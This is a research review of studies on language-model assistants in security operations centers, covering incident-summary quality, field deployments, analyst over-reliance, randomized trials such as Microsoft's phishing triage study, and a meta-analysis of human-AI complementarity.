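At the end of an investigation, an analyst writes a summary for auditors, lawyers and the people affected. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could write these summaries at Google. The study ran from July to December 2024 with 18 analysts, 50 past incidents and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed. The model received each ticket, including the notes analysts had written as they worked, and participants then saw its summary. These notes already record analysts' reasoning, but they can include hypotheses that later evidence contradicted.

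In the first experiment, 15 participants compared the original human summary of an incident with one written by the model alone. They preferred the human summary 128 times and the model's 83 times. They found factual errors in the model's summary in 42% of comparisons, but in the human summary in only 4%. In 35% of comparisons, they found that the model had left out important details. One of the model's summaries included a claim that a project's owner was working to improve security, which was not in the ticket. Another gave the impression that defences had blocked some malware before it ran, although its first stage had run.

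For malware incidents, participants chose the human summary 33 times out of 42, but for phishing and cryptocurrency mining they were almost evenly split. The model also included useful details that some human summaries lacked. Participants often complained that the model left out technical details, but some of these omissions may have come from its prompt, which specified two or three sentences without technical words.

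Summaries that analysts and the model produced together did much better. Participants edited 75 of the model's drafts, typically changing about a quarter of the text, and made at least one factual correction in 59% of them. Two analysts who had not taken part earlier then compared each edited summary with the original human-written one. They preferred the edited version in 116 of 150 comparisons and the human-written version in 17, and rated the other 17 about equal.

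This comparison probably overstates the model's contribution. Analysts wrote the original summaries during ordinary work, perhaps in a hurry, while participants wrote the edited ones for an experiment, with instructions on what a good summary contains. Participants also wrote 67 summaries from scratch under the same conditions. Those would have made a fairer comparison, but the two judges did not assess them.

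Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants found editing easier for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. Several said checking for errors was tiring. One valued writing summaries because it made him step back and check that he had answered the original questions and that his findings made sense. An analyst who accepts a finished draft could skip that check without noticing.

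### Assistants built inside SOCs

Participants in the study by Kramer and colleagues had to read up on incidents afterwards. Two research teams joined security operations centers (SOCs) and built tools there to see how analysts use assistants on current alerts.

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes fieldwork by two doctoral students at a multinational company in the second half of 2025. The 18 participants included analysts, managers and members of related security teams. According to *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), another account of the same fieldwork, everyone worked remotely, so the students observed through video calls and shared screens. After about a month they began to handle alerts themselves.

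The students built three tools that ran on small models inside the company to keep its data confidential. They mainly used Mistral 7B, partly because they had only part of one graphics processor. One tool wrote search queries for the SIEM. At first it relied on the vendor's published examples, and its queries often contained generic or invented values. The students then added a separate box for the alert's logs, and analysts contributed queries from their own investigations. After that, analysts used the tool more.

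Unlike the Companion, this tool can draw on stored queries. For each request, it retrieves the most similar examples and passes them to the model, so one analyst's query can help a colleague with a later case. However, the tool also stores the logs that analysts paste in, and attackers can sometimes write text into logs.

Before relying on an output, analysts checked whether they could quickly compare it with what they already knew, whether similar inputs gave consistent results, and whether the tool saved more work than it created. Hahn and colleagues based their findings on field notes, meetings and feedback. They did not measure accuracy or compare work with and without the tools, so the reported time savings are analysts' impressions. One new recruit said he began investigations with a tool that suggested the root cause of an alert. This could help him learn, but it also means he sees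 the tool's suggestion before forming his own theory.

The study of the Companion has more detailed records. Two doctoral students worked as tier 1 analysts in the university SOC during 14 months of fieldwork and opened the tool to experienced colleagues for the last four months. The Companion ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model small enough to run on the SOC's own hardware. It could read logs and tickets but could not change anything. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports that analysts filed for 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of the six participating analysts handled 100 of those tickets.

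Analysts kept at least some of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, its verdict on 67% and its recommendation on 69%. On 34 tickets they deleted a recommended action, usually while keeping most of the investigation. The paper's counts give this breakdown of verdicts:

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
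| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

When analysts disagreed with the Companion, they nearly always chose a less serious verdict. In the seven tickets that analysts changed from malicious to benign, the researchers found one clear mistake by the Companion. It had treated malware mentioned in the alert's background links as present on the machine. The other six disagreements were matters of judgment, such as how seriously to take an attack that the firewall had already blocked.

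Analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts. Since most alerts are harmless, all 38 may have been correct. But nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so the records can't show whether analysts would have caught a wrong verdict.

Evidence they could check persuaded analysts to use the Companion. In the first month they used it on only three tickets, because they did not trust its text summaries of lookups, even when correct. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts used it on 105 more tickets by the end of July and kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of those. Separate software takes the screenshots, so a text-only model can't invent them as it could a written search result. The screenshots still don't show whether the agent looked in the right place, as with the Defender search, or whether its conclusion follows from the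 evidence.

Analysts also reused more of the text when they had written the system prompt themselves. The typical report then scored 98% on the researchers' measure of similarity to the draft, compared with 70% under the original default prompt. The analysts' prompts may have improved the investigations, but they also set the report's layout, so some of the difference may only reflect style. Reports that analysts wrote from scratch still scored about 50% because they described the same incident as the draft.

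The researchers estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30–50% of their time per ticket, based on the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets took without it. Two analysts had median times below their estimates, at 9.9 and 7.6 minutes. The third took 20.6 minutes, which was longer than his estimate for a routine ticket but within his range for a complex one. These times include interruptions, so the actual work may have taken less time.

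### Reliance and missed attacks

One of the Companion's main users eventually said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That could be a sensible response to a useful tool, but many practitioners worry about this kind of dependence. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, held between January 2025 and April 2026, with 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and specialists who test defences by attacking them. All had experience with language models, but not the same ones, so the interviews don't assess any particular model.

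Participants rated five risks that the researchers had chosen in advance, including invented information, bias and data leaks. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead a SOC to miss attacks. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Earlier tools had overwhelmed analysts with false alarms, and now analysts might close a real alert because they trusted the model.

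A manager explained how this could happen without anyone deciding to hand over control. People find that a model works well, skip a review because that is easier, and keep skipping reviews until the model makes most of the decisions. Participants thought time pressure, fatigue and inexperience would make this worse, and that analysts might feel less responsible for a decision they shared with a model. Most said people should check a model's output, but a few admitted they didn't always do so.

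A majority wanted models to err towards false alarms. This would reduce missed attacks but increase work and alert fatigue. Analysts using the Companion already closed most of its uncertain alerts as benign, and they might also close a real attack among similar alerts.

Many participants wanted models to show their reasoning and sources, but others doubted that this would prevent over-reliance. A written rationale can be convincing even if it is wrong or doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Some participants also thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes. If so, junior analysts would be the least able to check an assistant's output, even though they stand to benefit most from using one.

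Participants often blamed poor answers on missing context. One manager's model kept flagging nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information about the backup schedule. Nearly all participants mentioned retrieval from the organisation's own documents as a remedy, but only one reported using it. A better model would still lack such local facts unless someone supplied them.

Error rates depend heavily on the model. GPT-4 from 2023, Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024 and Mistral 7B are all well behind current models, so the 42% rate of factual errors at Google doesn't indicate how often a newer model would be wrong. The findings about people may last longer, but they also depend partly on how good the model is. An analyst who finds an error in every second draft has good reason to keep checking. If only one draft in 500 contains an error, she will almost never find one, and a wrong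 benign verdict will look much like the correct ones.

Thurner and colleagues suggest testing this directly by having junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model. The researchers would vary whether the model's answers included reasoning, sources or confidence. Such a test should include some malicious alerts that the model wrongly labels benign, which none of these studies deliberately included.

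## Controlled trials of analysts working with AI

Researchers can test whether an AI assistant improves analysts' decisions by randomly assigning some analysts to work with it and others without it, on alerts with known answers. Companies that sell these assistants have run or paid for most of the trials in security. Analysts usually do better with the AI than without it, but few trials show whether analysts using the AI do better than the AI alone.

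### What a trial has to compare

Suppose analysts working alone judge 75% of alerts correctly, the detection system alone judges 85% correctly, and analysts who see its verdicts judge 80% correctly. A trial that compares only the two groups of analysts will correctly show a gain of 5 points, but the SOC would have judged another 5% of alerts correctly by using the system alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give the two comparisons separate names:

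- Human augmentation is the joint score minus the person's score alone, here +5 points.
- Human-AI synergy is the joint score minus the better of the person's and the AI's scores alone, here −5 points.

Synergy is another word for complementarity. Augmentation is still worth measuring where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out using the AI alone.

A system can help analysts without showing them anything, for example by silently moving the most likely attacks to the front of the queue. A trial that measures the effect of disclosure from system to analyst therefore needs four arms: the analyst alone, the system alone, the analyst with the system's silent help, and the analyst with the same help plus the system's verdicts and reasons. Measuring disclosure in the other direction would need further arms that vary what information the system receives from the analyst, and no security trial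 has yet included these.

Results also depend on the measure. Trials often report recall, which is another name for sensitivity, and precision, the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 weights missed attacks and false alarms equally, even though a missed attack is worse, so the arrangement with the best F1 may not be the one a SOC should choose.

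### Microsoft's phishing trial

James Bono of Microsoft ran the trial closest to this design and reported it in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Employees at large companies report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week to their SOC, and most are harmless. Microsoft's agent classifies each one as malicious or not and writes a short rationale. Bono does not name the language model behind the agent.

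The participants were 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, randomly assigned to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw its emails in random order, without any mention of AI.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails that the agent had judged malicious first, but was not told about the agent or shown its verdicts.
- The aware group (56) had the same order as the blind group and also saw the agent's verdicts, its rationales and its approximate accuracy.

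Each analyst judged 25 emails using screenshots, the message text, a list of links, and attachments made safe to open. Analysts who worked in good faith earned $35 to $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. The accuracy score gave four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors to see how analysts respond to them. For an attack, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached the rationale from a similar harmless email. Every queue contained four attacks and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, one attack with a false benign verdict, and one harmless email with a false malicious verdict. The agent's precision and recall were therefore both 80%, close to Microsoft's internal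 measurements on larger samples. The aware group was told that about 80% of malicious verdicts and 95% of benign ones were correct.

The agent as sold closes the emails it judges benign, and analysts never see them. Participants in the trial reviewed all 25, and Bono then calculated how productive they would have been if they had reviewed only the flagged ones. He compared the number of attacks found per minute with the control group's:

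| Malicious emails | Agent's precision | Attacks found per minute | Gain from skipping benign verdicts | Gain from seeing verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times control | 83% | 17% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% | 22% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% | 13% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% | 17% |

Most of the gain comes from the shorter queue. If 11.8% of emails are attacks, an analyst without the agent opens more than eight emails for every attack, while an analyst with a perfect agent opens only attacks. The calculation ignores attacks the agent wrongly closes, so an agent that flagged only one attack in ten would get the same productivity score if its precision were the same.

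The last column shows the measured effect of disclosure, based on the difference between the aware and blind groups. This is the combined effect of disclosing the verdict, the rationale and the accuracy figures. The rationale was in a separate text file, and the paper doesn't report how many analysts opened it. In the Sandia pilot, analysts seldom opened theirs.

The agent also changed how analysts spent their time:

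| | Minutes per attack | Minutes per harmless email | Minutes for all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.9 | 2.4 | 56.9 |
| Aware | 2.8 | 1.8 | 50.5 |

The paper gives the per-email times in seconds, but they are consistent with the totals only if they are in minutes. For the control group, 5 × 1.9 + 20 × 2.4 is 57.5 minutes, close to the reported total of 56.9. The aware group spent about 50% longer on each attack than the control group. Its time savings on harmless emails and on the whole queue were not statistically significant.

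### When the agent was wrong

Bono compared how often each group gave the same answer as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have reached the same answer anyway.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group agreed | Control group gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Benign, correct | 86% | 65% |
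| Benign, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The aware group was not significantly more likely than the control group to agree with malicious verdicts, right or wrong, so Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping them. Benign verdicts had a much larger effect. When the agent wrongly cleared attacks, the aware group missed 46% of them, compared with 17% in the control group. But when the agent correctly cleared harmless emails, the aware group wrongly flagged only 14% of them, compared with 35% in the control group.

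The verdict may not explain the whole difference in missed attacks. In the aware group, attacks with a false benign verdict always came after the first five emails, when analysts may have been more tired or expected fewer attacks. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its error rate would separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the order, but the paper doesn't report it.

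### Should the agent close benign emails itself?

Bono argues against showing analysts the emails that the AI has judged benign. Analysts tend to agree with these verdicts anyway, so reviewing the emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

Take 1,000 reported emails, of which 118 are malicious, and an agent with 80% precision and recall. It flags 118 emails, including 94 of the attacks, and judges the other 882 benign, including 24 attacks. If analysts behave as they did in the trial, the options for those 882 emails are roughly:

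| Treatment of benign verdicts | Attacks caught, out of 24 | Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts review them without seeing the verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |
| Analysts review them and see the verdict | 13 | 120 | 27 hours |
| The agent closes them | 0 | 0 | None |

Reviewers who see the agent's verdict tend to agree with it, but they still catch more than half of the attacks it missed, so the review is not pointless. The better argument for automatically closing the emails it marked benign is the time needed to review them. Reviewing the 118 flagged emails takes about five hours and finds 83 attacks, or about one every four minutes. Reviewing the emails marked benign takes about two hours for each attack found, and also produces false alarms that someone has to deal with.

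Whether two hours is too much depends on how much damage a missed email does. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, the review costs about $125 per attack caught, before counting the false alarms. That is cheap if a typical missed email leads to a stolen password and a break-in, but poor value if nearly all missed emails sit unopened because the recipients were suspicious enough to report them. The SOC might also have a better use for 27 hours of analysts' time.

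A SOC that wants people to check benign verdicts should consider hiding each verdict until the analyst has answered, because seeing it first makes the analyst a weaker check on the system. Analysts then find about seven more attacks with eight more hours of work, but they also raise many more false alarms.

The trial probably overstates how well reviewers would do in practice. Its false benign verdicts were attached to attacks that the agent had detected, and the attacks that a real agent misses may also be harder for people to spot. One in 20 benign verdicts was wrong in the trial, compared with one in 37 in the example, and people may be less alert when attacks are rarer. The 46% is also imprecise, because each of the 56 aware analysts saw only one false benign verdict.

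The paper also concludes that automatic closing doesn't reduce protection, but its results don't establish this. With an 80% accurate agent, analysts who reviewed only the flagged emails would have caught 70% of all attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a difference of 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. But his example of an acceptable change was 3 points either way, and a trial of this size can easily fail to detect a loss of 4 points.

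### What the analysts added to the agent

The trial had no separate arm for the agent alone, but its design fixes the agent's score at 23 correct verdicts out of 25. The error rates above give approximate scores for the other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Correct, out of 25 | Attacks caught, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 17.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Analysts review everything and see verdicts | 20.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
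| Analysts review only flagged emails | 23.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent alone | 23 | 4 | 1 |

Analysts make far fewer mistakes with the agent than alone, so augmentation is clear, but there is no sign of complementarity. When analysts review only the flagged emails, they correct about half of the agent's false alarms but also dismiss about one in eight of the attacks it had caught. The number of correct verdicts stays the same, but the mistakes become more serious. The agent alone does best under the trial's own weights, which count an attack four times as much as a harmless email, and also when a missed attack is treated as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

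The paper's headline 77% improvement in F1 assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. With that agent, the analysts' F1 is 0.93, while the agent's own would be 1. With the 80% agent, the analysts score 0.77 and the agent scores 0.80. The paper reports the analysts' scores but doesn't compare them with the agent's.

These results don't mean that a SOC should remove its analysts. The trial tested what analysts add when they examine much the same evidence as the agent, which is when a second opinion is least useful. The emails contained little that only a person could know, and participants couldn't phone the sender or ask a colleague whether an invoice was expected.

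### Other trials in security

Three other projects compared people with and without AI on security tasks. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Microsoft trial with professionals and novices. *Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) tested an investigation agent from Dropzone AI, and *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested chat assistants with non-experts. In all three, information went mainly from the AI to the participants.

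| Trial and task | Participants | Person alone | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, professionals | 147 | 9.07 of 15 | 9.74 of 15 | Not tested |
| Edelman and colleagues, novices | 149 | 7.15 of 15 | 9.67 of 15 | Not tested |
| Cloud Security Alliance, cloud storage alert | 148 (both alerts) | 68% | 97% | Not tested |
| Cloud Security Alliance, failed login alert | As above | 63% | 85% | Not tested |
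| Tariq and colleagues, phishing (F1) | 34 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Tariq and colleagues, intrusion (F1) | 24 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

In the Microsoft trial, participants investigated a simulated ransomware attack and a financial fraud carried out through a hijacked mailbox. Half of them had Copilot, which could summarise an incident, explain a script and suggest a response. Professionals with Copilot scored 7% higher overall, mostly because they understood scripts better, and were 23% faster after a statistical adjustment for accuracy. They were 26% slower at choosing a response, perhaps because this was the shortest task and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks closely matched Copilot's features. The professionals also lacked their usual tools, which may have made Copilot look more useful.

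The missing AI-alone arm matters most for the written summaries. Professionals with Copilot included an average of 6.95 of 15 key facts, compared with 4.67 without it, but they could paste in Copilot's own summary, so their score may mostly reflect the quality of Copilot's text. A language model graded the summaries, and the researchers did not ask it to check for unsupported claims, which were a common fault in the summaries at Google.

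The novices believed that Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, but the control group took only 5 minutes longer, partly because many of its members gave up. This gap is a reason for caution about analysts' own estimates of time saved. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) later found that IT administrators were 35% more accurate and took 30% less time with Copilot, but again did not report how Copilot would have done alone.

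The Dropzone study found larger gains. With AI, participants took 58 minutes instead of 105 on the first alert and 30 instead of 78 on the second, according to Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*. Dropzone states on the same page that it commissioned the study. In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) describes the company as a member that supported the project but had no influence on its content.

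Published accounts of the results disagree. The accuracy figures in the table come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) and imply gains of 29 percentage points on the first alert and 22 on the second. The press release swaps these two figures. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports accuracy of 86% and 81% for the group without AI, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points.

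Two alerts are also too few to show how analysts behave when the agent is wrong. If Dropzone's conclusion was right both times, then every mistake in the assisted group came from an analyst who departed from it, and the agent alone would have scored 100%. The two groups' similar confidence, about 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, doesn't show whether analysts checked the agent's work, although Virtualization Review takes it as evidence against over-reliance. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in the unassisted group, which was just as confident as the assisted group but far less accurate.

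The alliance also concludes that AI made analysts more resistant to fatigue. The completeness of AI-assisted analysts' investigations fell by 16% between the first alert and the second, compared with 29% for the other group. However, the two alerts were different, which could explain part of either decline.

Tariq and colleagues did test the AI alone, and people working with it scored higher than either did separately on both tasks. This is fragile evidence of complementarity because the tasks were so small. The phishing task had only six emails, and the scores for the model, Llama 2 7B, correspond to catching all three phishing emails and wrongly flagging two of the three legitimate ones. If it had cleared one more legitimate email, its F1 would have been 0.86, higher than the joint score. The intrusion task had four events, two of them attacks, and GPT-4's score corresponds to catching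 one attack and raising no false alarms. If it had caught both, its F1 would have been 1. Everyone did the intrusion task alone first and then with GPT-4, so practice may also explain some of the gain. Both models are far behind current ones.

In their conversations with the assistant across the two tasks, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one after correct advice in 28 cases, and a right answer to a wrong one after incorrect advice in 8. In another 14 cases, they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. In the phishing task, they were more likely to follow advice that sounded definite, whether or not it was correct. The assistant pointed to specific parts of the email in nearly all its answers in that task, but stated a definite conclusion in only about half.

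### The meta-analysis

Outside security, there is enough research to look for general patterns. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

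| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI achieved alone.

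The phishing trial follows the second pattern. The agent was much more accurate than unaided analysts, and analysts who reviewed every email with its help scored between the two.

Explanations and confidence displays made no significant difference to joint performance in the meta-analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give them less attention. That suggestion may go too far, because the meta-analysis averaged over very different tasks and kinds of explanation and had too few studies to test whether explanations help only with certain types of AI. Showing confidence did help in the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, which held the task constant. Still, the meta-analysis result is a reason not to assume that more disclosure from system to analyst will improve decisions.

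The type of task mattered more. Tasks that required choosing between fixed options, as alert triage does, had a g of −0.27. Creative tasks, such as writing, had a g of +0.19, which was significantly higher than for decisions but not significantly above zero. Analysts' time may therefore be better spent writing incident summaries with AI than approving its verdicts. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average g was +0.22, but this was too uncertain to show a benefit.

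The meta-analysis excludes tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, because it requires a score for each working alone. Some investigations may be tasks of this kind, such as those that require both searching millions of log entries and talking to the clerk's manager. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a weak predictor of the result in any particular SOC.

Newer evidence has not overturned the main finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis updated by software as new studies appear, again found that human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Its margin of error, −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps with that of the earlier meta-analysis, so it does not show that combinations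 are getting worse.

### Are experts less prone to automation bias?

Many of the experiments behind these averages used students or people recruited online, who may have little reason to check an AI's answer. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) looked at whether this explains why some studies find automation bias and others don't. They counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Most of the nine tested either online workers, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or experts on tasks unlike their work. Three tested experts on familiar tasks and found much weaker bias. An effect of expertise is plausible but was not measured, since the tasks also differed in other ways and the breakdown of the nine studies adds up to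 ten.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task three years earlier. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice and could then change their answers. On the easier images, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public, but both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44% and 45%.

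The cadets were also much better at the task. They were right 77% of the time in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two options. The difference in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but it could still come from motivation or greater familiarity with AI in 2025.

Expertise did not prevent the problem in the phishing trial. The professionals were doing familiar work and were paid for accuracy, but they still missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had called benign. Some of them may have been right to trust it, though. Suppose an analyst finds one of these emails suspicious. Control analysts flagged 83% of such attacks but also 35% of harmless emails, so an attack is only about 2.4 times as likely as a harmless email to make her suspicious. She has been told that 5% of benign verdicts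 are wrong, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 2.4 gives odds of about 1 to 8, or an 11% chance of an attack. With four points at stake for an attack and one for a harmless email, flagging is worthwhile only if that chance is above 20%, so she should accept the verdict.

Analysts can therefore follow wrong advice without automation bias, if they have accurate information about the system and their payment scheme makes false alarms expensive. If a missed attack were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging would fall to 9.1%, and the same analyst should flag the email. A trial could test this by varying the penalty for missed attacks and measuring how often analysts overrule the agent.

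The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. In many SOC tools, accepting a verdict takes one click but overruling it requires a written reason, so the design may encourage analysts to agree.

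Reliance can also change over months, which none of the security trials could measure. The same report cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. If analysts lose skill in the same way, a trial that tests them in their first hour with AI will overestimate how well they catch its mistakes a year later.
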